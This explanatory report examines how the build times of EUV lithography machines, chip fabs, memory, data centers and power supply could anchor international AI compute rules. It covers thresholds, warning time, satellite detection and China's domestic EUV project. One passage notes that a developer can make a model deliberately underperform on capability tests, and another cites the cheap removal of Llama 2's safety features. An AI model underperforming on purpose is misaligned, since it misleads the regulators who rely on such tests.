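# Construction Lead Times of Chip Factories, Data Centers and Power Supply as Anchors for AI Rules

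## What AI computing is made of and how long each part takes to build

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT depend on specialized chips, the factories that make the chips, the data centers that house them, and the power plants and lines that supply the data centers. People in the field call the computing power this equipment provides "compute". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute comes from hardware that sits in a particular place and takes time to make.

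Lead time, the time from a decision or an order to working capacity, ranges from a few months for a rack of servers to several years for a chip factory. These differences matter for AI rules because governments take a long time to agree on rules, and whatever a rule governs must exist and still be important when the rule takes effect.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. One training run of a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular models handle a great many requests. Sastry and colleagues judged that inference therefore already took up most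 AI compute by 2024.

### From lithography machine to training run

The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Chipmakers install these machines in fabs, which are factories that make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips, rely on the fabs of the Taiwanese company TSMC for their processors, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the scale of AI hardware from public evidence such as satellite images and building permits.

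After a processor comes off the wafer, it still needs memory that can supply data quickly enough before it is a usable AI chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows much denser connections than conventional packaging. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of the chip components that Epoch AI tracks.

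Manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers, together with ordinary processors and network links, and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of such racks, plus the equipment that cools and powers them. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, so analysts can identify an AI data center in satellite images by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

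A data center can draw power from the public grid, on-site generation, or both. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, starts on gas turbines at the site and adds a grid connection as it grows. Epoch AI estimates the cost of construction and computing equipment at $32 billion for the 875-acre site. Once the chips, building and power are in place, a developer can train a model.

### The units

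FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. It measures the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast hardware does that work.

Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets this at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which most leading training runs use, to Epoch AI's knowledge. Nvidia's headline figure is twice as high because it assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which those runs don't use. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Tennessee, at 1.4 million in 2026.

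A worked example shows how the units fit together. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that its training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cluster that did the work had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Then:

- Speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- Time at that speed: 5 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

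Chips do not run at peak speed for a whole month, so the real run must have taken longer. The finished Abilene site, at an estimated 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, could in principle perform the same total FLOP in about three days because it performs more of them per second.

Electric power is also measured in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, including the AI chips, the servers around them and the network between them. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To estimate peak facility power, Epoch AI multiplies peak IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. An AI chip that draws one kilowatt accounts for about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power with its share of the other computing equipment, and for 2.1 to 2.4 kilowatts of facility power. The phrase "a 100-megawatt data center" can therefore mean either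 one. Across the 99 data centers in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

### Rough lead times

The times in the table are orders of magnitude, which later sections examine one by one. They rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

Asked about new competition, TSMC head C.C. Wei told analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. The industry site SemiWiki published the exchange, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* places the same estimate in the company's results for the first quarter of 2026.

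ASML takes 22 weeks to build an EUV machine and is cutting that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. But the company has nearly sold out its production for 2027, so a new buyer will wait longer for a production slot than for the build itself.

The packaging and memory rows are based on recent shortages. They are rougher than the other rows because how long a shortage lasts depends on demand as well as building speed. Packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC's expansion eased the shortage during 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. The wafer and power rows are industry rules of thumb.

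Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI's first Colossus cluster was unusually fast, reportedly taking 122 days.

| Link | What the time covers | Rough time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machine | Building and testing one machine | 4 to 5 months; a year or more with the queue | The Next Web |
| Fab | Construction, then the rise to full output | 3 to 5 years | SemiWiki |
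| Wafer | Processing in a working fab | A few months | Rule of thumb |
| Advanced packaging | Adding enough capacity to ease a shortage | About a year | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | Adding enough capacity to ease a shortage | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Server | Sale of the chip to use in a data center | About 3 months | Epoch AI (an assumption) |
| Data center | Empty land to operation | Up to 2 years | Epoch AI |
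| Power supply | Grid connection or on-site plant | 1 year to several | Rule of thumb |
| Training run | Computation for one leading model | 1 month to several | Worked example above |
| *For contrast: leading model* | *Time until another model takes the top score* | *About 7 weeks* | The Decoder |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total lead time, because companies work on several links at once and a new data center usually gets its chips from fabs that have been running for years. The table also leaves out replacement time, the time a party cut off from a supplier would need to build its own equivalent. ASML can build another EUV machine in months, but the technology behind it took decades and billions of dollars to develop, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

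### The interval between leading models

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. From February 2024 on, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The pace was similar after GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, with the next four records coming at intervals of 56, 28, 49 and 47 days, according to the release dates Epoch AI lists.

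Some of these steps were small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point on an index whose top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A change of leader is therefore less significant than a new generation of technology, but even a single company's flagship model does not stay current for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than eleven weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

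### The pacing objection

Intervals this short are the basis of the pacing objection: AI changes faster than states can agree on international rules and revise them.

In its strongest form, the argument is that negotiators can base a rule only on the AI they know, but then need years to settle a text, win ratification at home and set up inspections. A rule that inspectors can enforce needs a target, the thing it governs, and usually a threshold, the number at which it applies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in January 1993 after more than a decade of talks, and came into force in April 1997. If an AI treaty took the same four and a quarter years from signature to force, with no time at all for the talks, about thirty models would lead the field in that period, at seven weeks each. Epoch AI describes the compute behind the largest training runs as growing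 about fivefold a year. If that growth held, the compute would increase roughly 900-fold over the same period.

By then, ordinary commercial models would exceed the threshold, leaving inspectors with far too much to examine. Better algorithms would also let a developer reach the capabilities that had worried the negotiators while using less computation than the threshold allows.

Even national rules, which are much quicker to issue, have this problem. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The drafters meant it for future systems, and in February 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached it. They noted the concern that such thresholds have to change as algorithms and hardware improve. Grok 4 came out twenty months after the order, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used five times as many operations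 as the threshold.

On this view, a clause that allows for revision does not help much. Every revision needs the consent of states that by then know who would gain and who would lose, so revising is slow too, and the rule never catches up. Because governments can foresee this, they have little reason to spend years negotiating the rule, and even less to give up anything valuable for it.

The proposed answer is to write the rule about an anchor, a physical thing that changes slowly, such as a machine, factory or site, so that the rule's target still exists many model generations later.

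## Why a slow physical input might give a rule a lasting target

The argument for writing AI rules about anchors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot train leading AI models without very large amounts of computing hardware.
2. Governments can find this hardware, count it and withhold it.
3. Hardware takes much longer to add or replace than a model does.
4. So a rule about hardware will still have something to govern after many generations of models.

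The evidence for the first premise is that models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Cheaper chips therefore explain only part of the growth, and the rest came from spending more on larger clusters. Those clusters matter for anchors because they need buildings and power.

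### The properties of hardware

For the second premise, Sastry and colleagues name four properties of hardware. It is detectable because, even in 2024, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. Access to algorithms is much harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Hardware is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds.

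The remaining property is concentrated supply. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Each dual-use product on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute above the other inputs to AI, and above the finished model. The ratings are their judgments and not measurements.

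| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A long lead time adds to these properties by keeping a list of factories accurate for longer. If a company could build a chip factory in a month, inspectors could still see it and count its output, but their list would go out of date as fast as a list of models. Most of the leading-edge fabs that will be at full output in three years are already under construction, so negotiators can know roughly what their rule will cover. Construction also reveals new capacity before it starts operating. Sastry and colleagues come close to this point when they call the supply chain "inelastic", meaning that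 producers cannot increase supply quickly, and note that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets wait months or years for large orders.

However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is narrowing. Meters built into chips to record how much computation they do would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ansari puts the total, five and a half to eight years, on the same order as the period of concentration. If a rule depends on these meters, the few manufacturers it relies on could lose their dominance at about the time the meters are ready.

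### Four durations

The third premise, that hardware is slow, can refer to lead time, replacement time, working life (how long an asset stays in use once running), or threshold life (how long the number in a rule still separates the cases its drafters wanted to cover from the rest).

One of these four durations can be long while another is short. An EUV machine, for example, has a short lead time but a very long replacement time. The two are much closer for the shell of a data center. Construction can take up to two years, but a country with a capable building industry can do the work itself, so cutting it off from foreign builders would cause little delay.

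Servers have a short lead time but run for years, so a ban on new sales would leave existing ones in use.

The working life of a data center, which might be decades, is also a poor guide to how long a power threshold will keep its original meaning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and reports that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Suppose a rule covers every site whose computers draw more than 100 megawatts. It would cover a site with 100,000 H100s, but a year later, at that rate of improvement, a new site could match that computing capacity with about 81 megawatts and fall outside the rule.

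Which duration matters depends on what the rule does. An export ban relies on replacement time, while monitoring construction sites relies on lead time. A register of installed chips goes out of date unless the chips have a long working life. Any rule that sets a numerical threshold also has a threshold life. The fact that chip factories take years to build is therefore a good argument for some rules but nearly irrelevant to others.

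### Warning time

For rules that watch construction, the useful quantity is warning time, the time left to act before a project comes into use:

**warning time = lead time − detection delay − decision time**

Suppose a data center takes 24 months to build. Inspectors notice it after 3 months, and the responsible body needs another 12 months to choose a response. That leaves 24 − 3 − 12 = 9 months to stop the project or negotiate about it.

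Now suppose the developer fits out an existing building in 4 months, about as long as xAI reportedly took over its first Colossus cluster. The warning time is 4 − 3 − 12 = −11 months, so the decision comes 11 months after the computers start work. Even if inspectors noticed the project on its first day, the decision would still be eight months late. The body would have to decide much faster, for instance by agreeing in advance what it will do when it finds an undeclared site.

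The detection delay starts when the lead time does. If the 24 months include half a year of design and permits, inspectors who rely on satellites lose that half year because there is nothing to see on the ground. Records can help, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could expose a hidden project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that burying a power line to a secret site would itself be long, visible work. Conversions of existing sites are harder to spot from outside, and the paper suggests sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters in case somebody has turned one into a data center.

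A site must also be large enough for inspectors to notice, or a long lead time gives no warning. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. It relies on a single test of an image classifier, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and inspectors may never notice it.

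*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a model with a similar structure. Two countries pause AI development, and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The time the leader needs to detect this and restart its own program must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding compute during the pause.

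A promise to detect cheating within a year would therefore become less and less useful. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have met their deadline, but the follower is already ahead. Construction has the same problem, since if builders get faster while committees take as long as before, warning time shrinks even though the rule hasn't changed.

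In Gan's model, detection also does not have to be certain to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. As the catch-up time falls, deterrence takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months that monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. These results depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so the direction of change is more informative than the exact timing.

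### Why a target can outlast its threshold

A rule's target is usually a kind of thing, such as a lithography machine or a large computing cluster, and it goes out of date when the industry changes its methods. The rule's threshold is a quantity, and quantities in AI change every year.

Besides setting a threshold for training runs, the US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough networking and could exceed 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-2024 the leading data centers had about twice that many, and Colossus 2 has about 28 times as many. A government that wants to know who can train leading models would still ask about large clusters, but a threshold of 10^20 no longer singles out the largest. Ansari notes that a new executive order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

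Updating a threshold is hard because it may need to move in either direction. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, regulators should raise it. Cheaper chips complicate the decision further because they bring more small developers over the threshold, which makes oversight more expensive, even though a model trained with a given amount of compute is no more dangerous than before.

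The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed number to help identify a changing group of models. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes as the field advances. The act presumes that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can amend that figure. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, legislators amended the act in 2026 and it will take full effect in 2028. *Beyond Training* (2026) still gives the figure as 10^25, about a fiftieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

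Regular review is the usual remedy. Sastry and colleagues recommend it at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler at least every couple of months. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one fixed at a tenth of the compute behind the largest model so far. Governments would not have to renegotiate it for each update, but as the largest runs grew, the threshold would rise past models that had once worried the drafters, whether or not those models had become safe.

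How much damage an outdated threshold does depends on what the rule targets. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a rule on new chips works at almost any threshold, because the chips come from a few factories and inspectors can track each one from there. A rule that depends on finding hidden sites fails once the sites that matter are too small to detect. If better algorithms keep reducing the hardware that a dangerous model needs, the rule on new chips should last longer.

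### Hardware as a proxy for capability

The general case against anchors is that governments care about what AI can do, and hardware is only a proxy for that. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, acknowledge a chain of imperfect correlations from training compute to a model's error on its training task, then to its capabilities, and then to risk. A rule about hardware adds another imperfect step, because chip owners may not use their chips to train models.

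The proxy clearly fails in some cases. AlphaFold 2 used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it outperformed humans at predicting the shapes of proteins. Sastry and colleagues also cite researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

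Defenders reply that a proxy can still select cases for closer inspection. Heim and Koessler call this an "initial filter". A regulator can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but they can't be run until a model exists, and a developer can arrange for the model to do badly on them. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment.

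This is a good reply when the filter catches too many models. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork, and under the AI Act it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The reply is weaker when the filter catches too few, because nobody re-examines a model that falls below the threshold.

Inference makes such misses more likely. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training, but might take only 10^24 if the model does much more computation each time it answers. None of the existing thresholds the paper reviews attaches any duty to inference. Because the same chips can do both training and inference, a rule about hardware would count a large cluster in either case, though small clusters would still escape.

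The filter reply also supports only some uses of an anchor. It justifies registering a data center or sending inspectors to it, but not a treaty that caps the number of chips a country may own. A cap relies on the hardware count alone, with no closer look afterward. Justifying one requires the further claim that the most capable models will keep needing the most hardware. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, expect this to hold as long as adding compute keeps improving models. Even then, a cap would limit who can build the most capable models of the day, but would not stop others from reaching any fixed level of capability later with fewer chips and better algorithms.

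## Supply of EUV lithography machines

Every leading-edge fab depends on EUV machines from ASML, so these machines are the earliest point in the supply chain at which a rule on AI chips could apply. They are few enough to count. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them. The most advanced are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Price estimates range from $250 million to $400 million per machine.

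### How the machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate, the mask, and projects the pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. A standard formula gives the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a pattern of repeated lines:

**smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

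The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the manufacturing process. In mass production, k is about 0.3 at best. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and the standard machines have an NA of 0.33, so they can print a half-pitch of about 12 nanometers. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers. The best of them, immersion machines, project the light through a film of water to reach an NA of 1.35. They can print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometers.

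EUV light is hard to produce, and most of it is absorbed inside the machine. The machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and fires a laser at them 50,000 times a second. According to Patel, the laser hits each bead three times, twice to spread it into the right shape and once to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Reuters puts the plasma's temperature at 200,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and uses curved mirrors instead of lenses. Even a good EUV mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that hits it, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten reflections. A commercial machine therefore needs a very powerful light source.

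The mask and the wafer sit on moving platforms called stages. The two stages move quickly in opposite directions while the machine exposes an area of 26 by 33 millimeters, then the wafer shifts so the machine can expose the next area. Patel puts the stages' acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. A finished chip has dozens of patterned layers, and each must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers.

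ASML makes only part of an EUV machine itself. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the German company Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors, which take months to produce. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and that the whole supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. Anyone copying the machine has to match every major part, because the errors add up. Even a perfect stage is of little use if a mirror's curve is slightly flawed. Few people know how to make these parts, and much of their knowledge comes from years of practice.

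### Building time, waiting time and development time

ASML plans to cut the time it takes to build a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 without relying on a new factory. According to The Next Web, the company is shortening its tests, giving production the clean-room space that research used to occupy, and clearing bottlenecks at suppliers. If ASML builds 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each, it has about 28 under construction at any time. In the same space, at 15.5 weeks each, it could build about 92 a year if its suppliers kept up.

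After a machine leaves the clean room, ASML has to take it apart, fly it to the customer on many planes, then reassemble and test it before it can print chips. Patel says this takes many months.

Including time in the queue, a buyer waits more than a year for a machine, and by October 2026 some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). But the queue depends on demand as well as supply, and it could shrink quickly if chipmakers cut their AI plans. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order is not a sale. While the queue stays long, it helps inspectors, because ASML's order book shows a year or more ahead who expects to receive machines.

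Developing the technology took far longer. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips came in 2019. According to Patel, ASML had EUV working to some extent in the early 2010s, but the machines were too inaccurate and unreliable for a fab, and it took another five to seven years to get them into mass production.

People who call EUV a "decade-scale" barrier usually cite these 18 years. The first company took that long when nobody knew whether the method would work. The figure doesn't measure how long a country that can study a finished machine would need to build its own, and it is irrelevant to how fast ASML can now make more machines.

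### Output and upgrades

ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for low-NA machines, the standard type, at around 65. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027 and is investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. If both increases happen, output will more than double between 2025 and 2028.

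ASML's third-quarter results, published on October 14, 2026, suggest that even this will be too little. Sales reached a record €11.7 billion, and chief executive Christophe Fouquet said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. ASML is looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028, and started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. It will also raise prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*.

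Forecasts of a hard limit on EUV machine production have quickly become outdated. In March 2026, Patel expected about 80 machines in 2027 and only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. He argued that ASML's suppliers did not believe in the demand and would be slow to react. Four months later, ASML was considering about 110 for 2028. Patel may still be right that the supply of mirrors and light sources will limit ASML's output. But his forecast rested partly on these companies' caution, which can change much faster than they can train optics engineers.

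Owners can also increase capacity by upgrading the machines they already have. Printing a layer takes a certain dose of light, so a brighter source lets a machine finish more wafers per hour, until the speed of the stages becomes the limit. Patel says the industry is working to raise source power from 500 watts to 1,000. If upgrades made 300 installed machines 20 percent faster, the gain would equal the capacity of 60 extra machines, nearly all of ASML's planned output for 2026.

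ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed equipment in the third quarter, up from €2.76 billion in the second. These figures include DUV machines, so they don't show how much EUV capacity the upgrades added. Nordqvist also notes that faster lithography yields more chips only if the rest of the factory keeps pace. Still, a treaty that capped the number of EUV machines would let capacity grow through upgrades unless it also covered upgrade kits or counted the wafers that machines can process.

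High-NA machines also complicate the count, and ASML's figure of 65 excludes them. Their larger mirrors raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest half-pitch from about 12 nanometers to about 7. A fab can then print in one exposure some layers that would take a low-NA machine two or more. But each exposure covers only half the area, so a very large chip needs two exposures joined edge to edge. Counting each high-NA machine as one low-NA machine would keep a rule simple but misjudge how much some fabs can produce.

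### How many machines a gigawatt of AI chips takes

Patel estimates that three and a half EUV machines, working for a year, can print the chips for one gigawatt of data center capacity. He bases this on Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. One gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of memory. (These process names are labels for generations and do not give the size of anything on the chip.) The calculation runs as follows:

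- Processor wafers: 55,000 × 20 EUV exposures each = 1.1 million exposures
- With the 5-nanometer and memory wafers: about 2 million exposures
- One machine in a year: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90 percent uptime ≈ 590,000 exposures
- Machines needed: 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5

The estimate of machines per gigawatt is most sensitive to the speed of the machines. Patel deliberately ignores upgrades, and at 100 wafers an hour the figure falls to about 2.5. A chip design that does more work per watt would add computing capacity but leave the number of machines per gigawatt roughly unchanged, so the ratio is a poor measure of FLOP/s. The figure also assumes that the fab has enough of every other tool, and it comes from a spoken estimate in round numbers.

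The machines keep working after the first year, so three and a half of them can make the chips for another gigawatt every year. The growth of AI is therefore limited by the whole installed fleet, not just the latest deliveries. The table starts from Patel's fleet of 250 to 300 machines and adds ASML's planned deliveries, assuming that all machines stay in use. The last column is an upper limit because EUV machines also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

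| End of year | Low-NA machines added | Installed fleet | Gigawatts of AI chips per year, if the fleet made nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 250–300 | 70–85 |
| 2026 | About 65 | 315–365 | 90–105 |
| 2027 | About 85 (planned) | 400–450 | 115–130 |
| 2028 | About 110 (under study) | 510–560 | 145–160 |

By Patel's ratio, about 70 machines, roughly a quarter of the fleet at the start of 2026, could print enough chips in a year for all 20.4 gigawatts in Epoch AI's database of data centers. AI capacity would therefore keep growing even if ASML stopped delivering machines, and growth would slow only once chipmakers had no more EUV time to move from phones and PCs to AI. Patel expects the supply of machines to become the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029.

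Even one EUV machine, a small part of the fleet, can print enough chips each year to draw about 0.3 gigawatts, more than twice as much as a cluster with 100,000 H100s. If inspectors lost track of three or four machines, they would miss about a gigawatt of chips a year, but whoever had the machines would still need a working fab and spare parts.

The price of EUV machines does little to limit their use. Patel estimates that three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data center capacity they make possible. A tax or price rise on the machines would have to be very large to change anyone's plans for a data center.

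### China's attempt to build its own

ASML has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, because the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales. China's effort to build its own is therefore the only real test of how long it would take to replace ASML's machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made any working chips.

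The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. Analysts had expected China to need a decade to match the West on chips. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, thinks the project is technically feasible and notes that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists.

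Reuters also reports that the project still depends on foreign equipment. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries, and the prototype contains export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. The optics are the weakest point, because researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. Salvaged parts can be enough for a prototype, but auctions of used equipment can't supply a production line. If the machine prints its first chip with foreign parts, China will have shown that it understands the technology but will still have to learn to make those parts.

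News since then suggests slow progress. As of August 2026, the prototype had still produced no chips, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, as WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports. The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source is three to five years from mass production.

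Fifteen watts is 3 percent of the 500 watts that Patel gives for ASML's light source. If speed fell in proportion to power, a machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour at 500 watts would expose about two at 15 watts. Such a machine could show that the optics work and might print a few chips for the military, but it could not make enough chips for a data center.

China's record with older machines is another guide. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines only in 2026, for limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). ASML had such machines on the market in the mid-2000s. The 20-year gap overstates the difficulty, since Chinese fabs could buy ASML's machines for most of that time and had little reason to wait for a domestic one. But the new machines are still few and not fully domestic. James gives a target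 of five a year, against ASML's 130. The leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

From late 2026, China would need about two to four years to make a first chip with its own EUV machines and perhaps seven to eleven to reach volume production. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to manufacture many of them. If the first chips come in 2030 and the step to mass production takes five to seven years, as it did for ASML, China would reach volume production between 2035 and 2037. If the first chips come in 2028, the government's date, and the step takes five years, it would do so in 2033. These volume dates are little more than an extrapolation from one company's history. China might move faster than ASML did, because it is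 copying a known design with thousands of engineers and state money. It might also move more slowly, because ASML could buy parts from the best suppliers in the world and China has to replace them.

### Making AI chips without EUV

A country without EUV machines can still make AI chips. Patel says that all of China's 7-nanometer and 14-nanometer production uses DUV machines from ASML. Fabs use multiple patterning to make lines closer together than a DUV machine can print in one exposure. One method splits the pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another, each in the gaps left by the previous ones. Another prints a line, coats its two sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two lines in its place.

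Using DUV instead of EUV adds steps. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 lithography exposures, of which 20 use EUV. If a fab replaced each of those 20 with three or four DUV exposures, the total would rise to between 110 and 130, so the same machines would finish far fewer wafers. The fab would also need more etching and coating equipment for the steps between exposures.

Yield, the share of chips that work, also falls, because each additional exposure adds a chance that a misaligned pattern or a speck of dust ruins a chip. If each of the 40 to 60 extra exposures ruined 1 percent of the chips, between a third and almost half of the chips would be lost. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since China's chipmakers do not publish their yields. Some losses shrink with practice, and a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay for the rest.

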